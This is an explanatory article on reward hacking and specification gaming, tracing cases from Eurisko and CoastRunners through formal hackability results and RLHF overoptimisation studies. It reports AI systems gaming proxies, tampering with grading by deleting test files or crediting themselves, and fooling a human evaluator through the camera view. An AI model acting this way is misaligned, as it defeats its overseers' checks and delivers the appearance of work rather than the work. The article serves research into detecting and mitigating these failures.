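# Reward hacking and specification gaming

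## Early cases and the naming of the problem, 1975 to 2020

Reward hacking happens when an AI agent raises the score its designers gave it to maximise and, in doing so, fails or harms the purpose behind the score. In the best-known case, researchers at the AI laboratory OpenAI trained a program in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around it. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by OpenAI's Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, reports that the boat settled in an isolated lagoon and circled there, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing each lap to their reappearance. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score averaged 20 percent above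 that of human players, without needing to finish the race.

The program is an agent, which in this field means anything that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. The rule by which it chooses is its policy. In reinforcement learning nobody tells the agent which actions are right. It acts, it receives a number (the reward) after each step, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Formally, the algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected total

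J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is an average over chance events, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing else about the boat's behaviour enters that sum. Fires and collisions matter only if they cost points.

The true reward is a score for what the designers wanted. In a boat race, they could have come close to it by rewarding finishing position, but for most tasks nobody can write the true reward down in full or measure it. In CoastRunners, the agent instead maximised a proxy reward, the game's points. Clark and Amodei had assumed that points would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. That assumption is fair for human players, who mostly race when told that a game is a race, but it failed when an algorithm searched only for points.

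*Specification gaming*, a 2020 DeepMind essay by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, traced the fault in CoastRunners to reward shaping, which gives an agent small rewards on the way to a goal because a single reward at the end is hard to learn from. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based, meaning that each reward equals the change in some measure of progress Φ. Leaving discounting aside, a move from state s to state s′ then earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so a boat that circles back to where it began earns no net reward for the lap. In CoastRunners, the targets kept reappearing, so the boat earned more reward on every lap.

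### Precedents in economics and computing

People had already met the same problem in dealing with each other. In a 1975 essay, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr collected cases such as universities that hope for good teaching but promote staff for research. That same year, the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. People now state Goodhart's law more bluntly, saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

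Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled the problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their worker divides effort among several tasks, and the strain on the worker depends only on the total effort. Higher pay for a task the employer can measure therefore draws effort away from tasks the employer can't measure, and under some conditions the best contract is a fixed wage with no performance incentives. They discussed tying teachers' pay to test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Designers who use reinforcement learning can't adopt the equivalent of a fixed wage, because an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does learns nothing.

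*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) made the link to machines explicit. A reward function, the rule that assigns a number to each action in each state, resembles a contract that fixes someone's pay in every contingency. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that nobody can write such a contract, because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting is costly, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield matched each of these reasons with a reason why rewards go wrong, and concluded that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their analogy is weakest at a point they stressed themselves, which is that law and custom fill the gaps in human contracts with implied terms, while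 reward functions have no such backing. If anything, this difference makes misspecification a worse problem for machines.

One early case in computing was Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built at Stanford from the late 1970s. It invented rules of thumb, tried them out in fields from set theory to war games, and kept the ones that did well. Every concept in it had a record of its creator and a number called Worth, with a maximum of 1000. In an example from the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, a weapon in a naval game might start at a Worth of 500 and sink to 100 if it performed poorly. H59, one of the first rules the program produced, soon reached 999. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, recalled excitement and then puzzlement, since nobody could see what H59 did that was so good. Close monitoring showed that whenever a conjecture of high worth appeared,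 H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers.

Lenat found this kind of trick hard to stop because Eurisko's rules had access to all of its code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually protected a small core of code that the rules could not modify. Other loopholes did not trouble him. One in the naval game suited his purpose, since he wanted to win a tournament under its rules, not to advance naval science. A hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough to run the ship.

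In 2013, Tom Murphy wrote a program that played old Nintendo games using a score inferred from a recording of his own play instead of one written by hand. It picked out the places in the game's memory whose values rose as he progressed, then searched for button presses that would raise them. This worked well enough to finish levels of Super Mario Bros. The program played Tetris badly, stacking pieces as they came without completing a single line. Placing a piece earns a few points, which probably registered as progress. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, the program paused the game and left it paused.

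### The diagnosis of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the general problem the name most researchers now use, "reward hacking". The paper listed avoiding it as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning, and illustrated all five with a fictional office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for an office free of messes, it might switch off its vision, cover the messes with something it can't see through, or hide from people who could point out new ones. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans, it might make more messes.

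They listed six causes, which overlap:

- **Partial observation.** The robot sees some of the office through imperfect sensors, so the designer pays for what it sees, and closed eyes then earn as much as a clean floor.
- **Complexity.** A more complicated agent has more ways to act, and the odds rise that one of them exploits a bug in the reward.
- **Abstract concepts.** A reward that refers to something like "tidy" may need a neural network to recognise it, and such networks give wildly wrong answers on some inputs.
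- **Goodhart's law.** Cleaning success may go with the amount of bleach used, until bleach becomes the measure and the robot pours it down the drain.
- **Feedback loops.** An advertising system that shows popular ads in larger type makes them more popular still, and clicks stop indicating which ads are useful.
- **Physical embedding.** Some sensor or chip has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough reach could alter it. Researchers often call this wireheading.

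Amodei and colleagues argued that if failures in many fields come from a few general causes, research on those causes is worth more than blaming designers for each mistake. They rejected the objection that the failures are all mistakes by particular designers, who should simply make fewer of them. Their evidence that the causes are general was only suggestive. The robot was imaginary, though the real cases they cited included an evolved circuit that was meant to keep time but instead became a radio, picking up emissions from a nearby computer. They wrote only that such cases suggest "a deep and general problem".

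"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed ten remedies and described their weaknesses. Three of the remedies, none of which the paper tested, reappear in later work. The first is to combine several proxies, by averaging them or taking the lowest. One behaviour is less likely to exploit them all, but some bad behaviours raise every proxy at once. The second is to train the reward function in advance and freeze it, so that the agent can't influence it during its own training. The function then can't learn from anything that happens afterwards, including the agent's exploits. The third is to plant trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, and to halt the agent if it uses one. The paper warned that a capable agent might recognise the trap, avoid it, and do its damage somewhere less obvious.

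### Collecting the cases

By 2018 researchers had begun to gather the stories that had circulated by word of mouth. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected such stories from a field that does not use reinforcement learning. In digital evolution, a computer keeps a population of candidate designs, copies them with random changes, and lets those that score highest on a "fitness function" leave the most offspring. The fitness function plays the same role as the proxy reward in reinforcement learning. The same failures occur under a quite different algorithm, which is a good reason to look for their cause in the measure.

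In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. He scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would walk on legs or wriggle like snakes. Instead he got tall, rigid towers that fell over, some of them somersaulting to keep up their speed. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began. Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump, and measured the highest point that their centre of gravity reached. Some scored well by being tall and standing still, so Krcah changed the measure to the height gained by whichever block had started lowest. The best new creatures scored nearly ten times higher than earlier jumpers, but they did not jump either. Each was a long pole with a heavy head, which toppled head first and swung its foot into the air.

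GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and keeping those that pass more tests. In one experiment, the fitness function compared each candidate's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs that were plainly still broken suddenly received perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the target files, and with nothing left to compare against, the test function gave full marks to that candidate and all its peers. In another experiment, GenProg was repairing a sorting program whose tests checked that the output was in order. It made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. Within a few years, coding agents built on language models would exploit their tests in much the same way.

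Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind started a public list of such behaviours in 2018, and it held about 60 by April 2020, when she and her colleagues published an essay on them. They called the behaviour specification gaming and defined it as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one case, a simulated robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Flipping the red block over also raised its bottom face and was easier than picking it up and placing it on the blue one, so the arm flipped it.

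Human feedback can also be gamed, as another case on the list showed. An agent was learning to grasp an object from the feedback of a person who judged its attempts through a camera. It moved its hand between the camera and the object and hovered there, so that it seemed to the person to have taken hold. A person watching might have rejected the flipped block, and Clark and Amodei had suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. In the grasping task, however, human judgement was itself the proxy, and the person could not tell from the camera view that the agent wasn't holding the object.

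Many entries on the list exploit bugs in simulators, like the walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argued that these cases matter even though the real world has no simulator to break. In their view the bug is incidental and the fault lies in the designer's assumptions, here that the simulated physics was sound. Someone who builds a system to manage city traffic may likewise assume, without ever saying so, that the routing software has no security holes. As tasks grow too large for anyone to check each detail, more of these assumptions will be false. The argument is persuasive up to a point, but if every false belief of the designer counts as part of the specification, almost any unwelcome result is a misspecification, and the term no longer separates one kind of failure from another.

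Krakovna and colleagues also conceded that the behaviour alone does not show a fault. For someone developing algorithms, an unexpected route to a high score is welcome, and the Go program AlphaGo showed the same inventiveness when it played Move 37 against Lee Sedol. They placed the flipped block and Move 37 on one spectrum and wrote that they had no objective way to tell the two ends apart. Only the designer's intention distinguishes them, as it did in the case of Lenat's 101 sailors.

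These collections don't show how common the problem is. Lehman and colleagues put out a call for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and chose 32 of them as a "greatest hits". Krakovna's list drew on earlier lists and on whatever people sent in. No one counted the training runs that went as planned, so the lists can't give a rate. Lehman and colleagues called this mismatch probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises its practitioners, but that doesn't tell us how many runs end in a surprise. The lists also leave out hacks that nobody noticed. Nor can they settle whether stronger agents game their objectives more. Krakovna and colleagues expected so, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, but testing this requires holding the task fixed and varying the agent. The lists do weaken the reply that each designer should simply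 have closed the loophole, since Krcah closed one and the next generation of creatures exploited another.

### Four terms

The terms that came out of these years overlap. The boat in the lagoon satisfies the literal objective but misses the intended outcome, which is specification gaming. It is also a case of reward hacking, because the objective is a reward and training increased it to the detriment of the race. Specification gaming is the broader term because it also covers cases without a reward. For example, if someone instructed a trained agent to collect as many points as possible and it headed for the lagoon, it would be gaming the instruction.

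Reward tampering is interference with the process that produces the reward. An agent that wrote a large number directly into the memory where the game keeps its score would be tampering. H59 did something close to this when it edited the record of who had discovered what, and so did the GenProg candidate that deleted the files used to grade it. The boat in the lagoon, by contrast, earned its points under the rules without interfering with the scoring.

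Goal misgeneralization, a term that came into use only after 2020, would arise in the boat story if the designers correctly rewarded only finishing, but every training course ran from east to west. The boat may then learn to sail west, and on a new course that ends in the north it would still sail west, skilfully. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with the platform game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level; when they moved it elsewhere, the agent tended to run past it to the end. To distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward hacking, one can ask how the behaviour would score under the reward used in training. The lagoon loop would score very well, while sailing west on the northern course would score nothing.

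Authors do not keep to these boundaries. Amodei and colleagues counted everything from the wasted bleach to the altered sensor as reward hacking, which makes tampering one variety of it. Krakovna and colleagues treated tampering as one of three challenges within specification gaming, and they counted the choice of training environment as part of the specification. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reuses the 2016 example of the cleaning robot, which now knocks a towel over itself to block its view, and calls the problem "reward gaming". Even the paper that supplied a formal definition in 2022 has circulated under two titles, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*.

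## When optimising a proxy makes the real outcome worse

The boat in the lagoon shows that optimising a proxy can go wrong, but a designer can't predict from that example when it will. From 2020 on, researchers looked for the conditions under which it does, first in a simple economic model and then in simulations, where they could compute the true reward and compare it with the proxy.

### Leaving something out

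*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a designer who rewards only some of the things people value, as incomplete contracts do. In the paper's model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall. The machine's proxy depends on fewer than L attributes, and the machine keeps raising that proxy as far as resources allow.

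Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. U is the sum of the four. The squares of the four may total at most 100, which stands for the limits of users' attention and of space on the page. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give no starting values or floor. Purely for illustration, suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

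| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility climbs to 20 and then falls below its starting value. This happens because each attribute uses budget equal to its square, so raising one from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. At the start, giving up a little diversity therefore frees enough budget for a large gain in revenue. At 5 the exchange is even, and beyond that each gain in revenue requires giving up more diversity than it is worth.

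Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Otherwise the machine could cut that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. The resulting loss can be small, and in the table it is only 1.9 points. Their main theorem shows that any omission can cause an unlimited loss if, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact (roughly, no attribute can run off towards plus or minus infinity while utility stays above u). Utility then ends below any given level, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Diminishing returns tend to make these sets compact.

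The recommender example shows the rise and fall but can't show unlimited loss, although the paper presents it as meeting the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that cutting an attribute always frees resources. In the recommender, the budget depends on the square of each attribute, so cutting an attribute frees resources only until it reaches zero, and a value of −8 uses as much of the budget as 8.

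The paper also considers two remedies. The first is to have the machine leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. But the designer would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down, and in the recommender example the rule would block all progress, because diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units. The second is to keep changing the proxy so that it always covers whatever people currently care about most at the margin. This guarantees improvement for a while, as long as the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to react.

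### Flawed rewards and stronger agents

The theorem concerns a machine that optimises its proxy to the limit, but an agent in training may stop far short of that. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how an agent's strength affects the outcome, which the early collections of anecdotes could not do. They kept the task and its flawed reward fixed and varied the agent, mainly by making its neural network between a hundred and ten thousand times larger.

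Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced or dropped a consideration, and one measured traffic speed only near a junction. With five of the nine, the true reward fell as the agents grew more capable. In four of those five, the fall was abrupt and came with a new kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues called this shift a phase transition.

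In the clearest case, cars join a motorway from a slip road. The agent controls some of the cars, and the others follow a standard model of human driving. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy is average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars and slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks kept their cars parked on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because cars on the motorway greatly outnumber those waiting to join, but it also lengthened the average commute, because some passengers never reached their destinations. Observing only the smaller agents would not have allowed anyone to predict this.

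In some of the other cases, more capable agents did no harm. One proxy for Riverraid rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, with the game's score as the true reward. Larger agents survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised their scores, though a few found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. Since Pan and colleagues designed the rewards to be flawed, five failures out of nine is weak evidence of how often an ordinary designer's reward will fail. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so a designer who checked the correlation would have approved several proxies that later failed.

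In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) repeated this kind of test with language models. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, into text. Some of the puzzles have both an observed reward (the proxy) and a hidden one (the true reward). In a boat race on a grid, the agent is supposed to complete laps, but it earns observed reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track.

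The prompts deliberately omitted the goal, so some of these failures may be misunderstandings. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. They concluded that unclear instructions were not the main cause, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking had scored 48 without being told. Still, the 31-point gain is evidence that the instructions mattered a good deal. Misunderstanding could also raise a model's score. In a puzzle that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the off switch for something to collect.

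Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, these models did badly on both measures. After training, the two largest looped on one tile in the boat race, earning about 22 in observed reward and about 0 in hidden reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned 24 in observed reward by running laps as intended, so looping brought no more observed reward than doing the task properly. The trained models found the loop first and never tried anything else. A longer memory of past moves, finer feedback on single steps and prompts that encouraged exploration did not help in the puzzles where the researchers tried them.

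This failure differs from the one on the motorway, where only a stronger agent found the exploit. A larger model even did somewhat better in a puzzle where the agent can take a forbidden shortcut while the supervisor is away. The hidden reward reached about 10 in the better runs at 7 billion parameters and about 25 at 14 billion, though it stayed about 15 points below the observed reward at both sizes.

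### Proxies that are safe for every policy

Experiments like these test one proxy at a time, after someone has trained an agent on it. A designer would prefer a guarantee that holds whatever path the training takes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out what such a guarantee would require. Write J₁(π) for the expected total of reward function R₁ under policy π, and J₂(π) for that of R₂. The two reward functions are hackable, over a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

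J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward R₁ and a true reward R₂ are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ increases the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and increasing the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each room. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is safe. It sometimes gives the same reward for results of different value, but it never gives a higher reward for a worse result. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is hackable. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then gets a higher reward than cleaning only the kitchen (2 rather than 1), but is worth less (2.5 rather than 3).

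Even the safe version is safe only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose cleaning either room earns 1 on the proxy, but the kitchen is worth 2 and the attic is worth 1. The robot can either clean the attic for certain or take a 90 percent chance of cleaning the kitchen. The attic earns 1 on the proxy and is worth 1, while the chance at the kitchen earns 0.9 on average and is worth 1.8. The robot therefore scores higher on the proxy by choosing the option that is worth less.

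Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every finite environment. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on the fact that expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action:

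J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less, and the sum runs over all states and actions. Each policy is then a point in a space of such counts, and each reward function is a direction in which value increases. If two reward functions point in different directions, then from any point with room on all sides one can take a small step that gains on the first and loses on the second. Considering only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because that set still has room on all sides.

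Finite sets of policies are an exception, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. Skalse and colleagues showed that, for any true reward over such a set, there is a non-trivial, unhackable proxy whose ranking differs from the true one. They constructed it by gradually changing the true reward until two policies of different value became equal, stopping before their order reversed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected a small gap in this proof, which fails if the counts of all the policies lie on a single line. The result has limited practical use because a designer would need the true reward to construct the proxy.

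The same 2026 paper extends the impossibility result from flawed rewards to flawed simulators, such as those in which earlier designers' walking robots slid along the ground. Over all stochastic policies, any non-trivial simulator whose ranking of policies differs from the real one contains a reversal. With simulators, limiting the choice to a finite set of policies is not a general way to avoid reversals. A short planning horizon does help. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most δ, no reversal exceeds ε in both simulator and reality as long as the agent plans fewer than about √(ε/δ) steps ahead.

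Skalse and colleagues called their own definition "arguably too strict". A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank just one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the difference is tiny and no training run would ever reach either policy. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies that do badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable partly because the robot could solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. A proxy can also be hackable without being hacked, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we can't tell whether a trained policy will do good or harm just from knowing that two rewards are hackable. The theorem rules out a guarantee, for almost any proxy, that improving the proxy will never make the real outcome worse, but it doesn't show how often training goes wrong.

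### Why the true reward rises and then falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a proxy lowers the true reward in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, blended each pair to create proxies at varying distances from the true reward, and optimised every proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3 percent of the runs, the true reward first rose and then dropped. That figure includes drops of any size and comes from random rewards, so it isn't a failure rate for carefully designed rewards.

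In their explanation, all the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces in the same space of action counts, and optimisation moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. This is like walking through a fenced field where the proxy increases to the north and the true reward to the north-east. Someone walking due north gains on both until they reach a fence that runs slightly north of west. Following the fence still takes them north, so the proxy keeps rising, but it takes them west faster than north, so the true reward falls. Whether this happens depends on the fences along the way and on the angle between the two rewards, with a smaller angle making a harmful turn less likely. Each new fence slows the walker's progress north, which makes a harmful turn more likely late in training.

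This picture suggests a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ. While the proxy's gain per unit of distance travelled stays above sin θ times its maximum slope, every reward within that angle must also be rising. The rule halts training once the gain falls below that threshold, because some possible true reward would then begin to fall. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment, because it stops for the worst possible true reward even when the actual one would have kept rising. About four runs in five had no drop to prevent, so the rule makes sense mainly where a drop would be very harmful. It may give no protection if the designer underestimates θ.

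In Karwowski and colleagues' account, the true reward can in principle fall and then recover as optimisation of the proxy continues. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proved a simpler pattern for some methods that use a proxy to select or reweight a language model's answers without retraining it. For these methods, as optimisation pressure increases, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.

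### Comparing with a base policy

Nearly every proxy is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, so it can't be used to distinguish the motorway reward from a harmless one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition that can. It starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy only if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The proxy is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the base policy.

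This definition fixes two faults. It requires correlation, which excludes rewards that nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also requires a loss relative to the base policy, rather than just any reversal. A designer would care about that loss because they could have simply used the base policy and done better. The definition also explains how a well-correlated proxy can fail in the motorway example. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, but human drivers hardly ever park permanently on a slip road, so the correlation is no guide to what happens if they do.

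Whether a result counts as a failure depends on the base policy it is compared with. In the recommender example, the final utility of 14.1 is a failure because the base policy started at 16. It would be a success if the base policy had started at 13, even though utility had reached 20 before falling.

The definition leads to a penalty. Measure all gains over the base policy in standard deviations, and split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder unrelated to it. Laidlaw and colleagues showed that the remainder can contribute at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to a gain in the proxy. Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from that of the base policy. Any gain beyond that amount must come from the true reward. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, for instance, the remainder can account for 0.6, so a proxy gain of 1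 guarantees a real one of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. With χ² = 4 the remainder could account for 1.2, and the same proxy gain guarantees nothing. They therefore trained agents to maximise

J(π, proxy) − λ√χ²,

where λ is larger when the correlation is weaker.

Chatbot developers already use a related penalty, the KL divergence, on the model's choice of words. Laidlaw and colleagues argued for penalising the situations an agent brings about as well as its actions. In the insulin simulator, giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

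They tested the penalty in three of Pan and colleagues' environments, in a tomato-watering puzzle from the gridworlds, and on a language model. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
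| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

Every agent did worse than its base policy without the penalty and better with it, though in the pandemic simulator the agent still missed most of the possible improvement. Penalising only the actions did not improve on the base policy in either the pandemic or the insulin simulator.

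These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues reported results for the penalty strength that worked best on the true reward, which a designer could not see. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, raised this objection and also found the method's worst-case guarantee weak. They trained agents against the least favourable reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and got better worst-case results. Their method still requires the designer to assume a value for the correlation.

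Both methods also keep the agent close to a base policy, so they need a good one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) addressed tasks that lack one. Its method trains an agent on the flawed proxy, collects preferences between that agent's behaviour and a mediocre reference policy's, and learns a correction that mainly lowers rewards the proxy had set too high. On Pan and colleagues' benchmarks, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

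## Language models trained on human preferences

Using people's preferences to repair a flawed reward still requires someone to write that reward first. Nobody can write even a rough formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers learn the whole reward from people's choices between answers, an approach called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes its standard three-stage form.

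Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to imitate good example answers. That model then writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and people pick the better answer in each pair. From these choices a separate network, the reward model, learns to give every answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), such that

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

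A lead of one point means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer 73 percent of the time, and a lead of two points means 88 percent. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, now the policy π, to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the model as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the answers the trained model gives. Suppose the trained model only gives answers of a kind that π₀ produced 1 percent of the time, in the same proportions as before. The divergence is then log 100, or about 4.6. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales, so a smaller λ shifts the model further towards high-scoring answers.

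Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without changing the language model. The language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The resulting divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

The reward model is a proxy in two respects. It predicts which answer people will choose, and people may choose badly. It is also trained on only a sample of answers, mostly typical of π₀, so it has to extrapolate as training changes the policy and the policy produces answers unlike any that people compared. Almost any such proxy is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, so the practical question is how far developers can optimise it before the answers get worse.

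### How much optimisation a reward model can take

Measuring reward model overoptimisation with human judges would take a very large number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. When they optimised language models against the proxies, the gold model's score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

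With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

- for best-of-n sampling, d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d).

Here α reflects how fast the score improves at first, and β how strongly overoptimization reduces it. If best-of-n sampling had α = 1 and β = 0.2 (invented values), the gold score would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. It would return to its starting value at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers, so best-of-n sampling is unlikely to undo all its gains in this example. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

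Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation, because random error in the proxy could not have caused it. If the proxy equals quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as quality, on average half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in quality, so more optimisation never does harm. With extrapolation, a reward model trained on examples in which longer answers were always better, for instance, may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Their results fit this explanation, since β shrank steadily as the reward models grew.

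A policy with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimize more than one with 1.2 billion. Optimizing against the reward model improved it less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. On Pan and colleagues' motorway task, by contrast, only the larger networks learned the exploit. Two policy sizes are too few to establish whether larger language models overoptimize more.

At a given divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Its effect was therefore like stopping the training early, which is still useful to a developer who knows when to stop. Gao and colleagues warned that the penalty's effect might depend on their training settings.

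Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tied the stopping point to the number of comparisons, M. In their theoretical model, answers vary in quality along a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy with a divergence of at most K can do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K answers, and the best of that many draws lies about σ√(2K) above average. But M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and nobody can tell which of the remaining answers are good. The achievable gain is therefore at most

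σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. This suggests letting K grow in line with log M. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one invites overoptimization.

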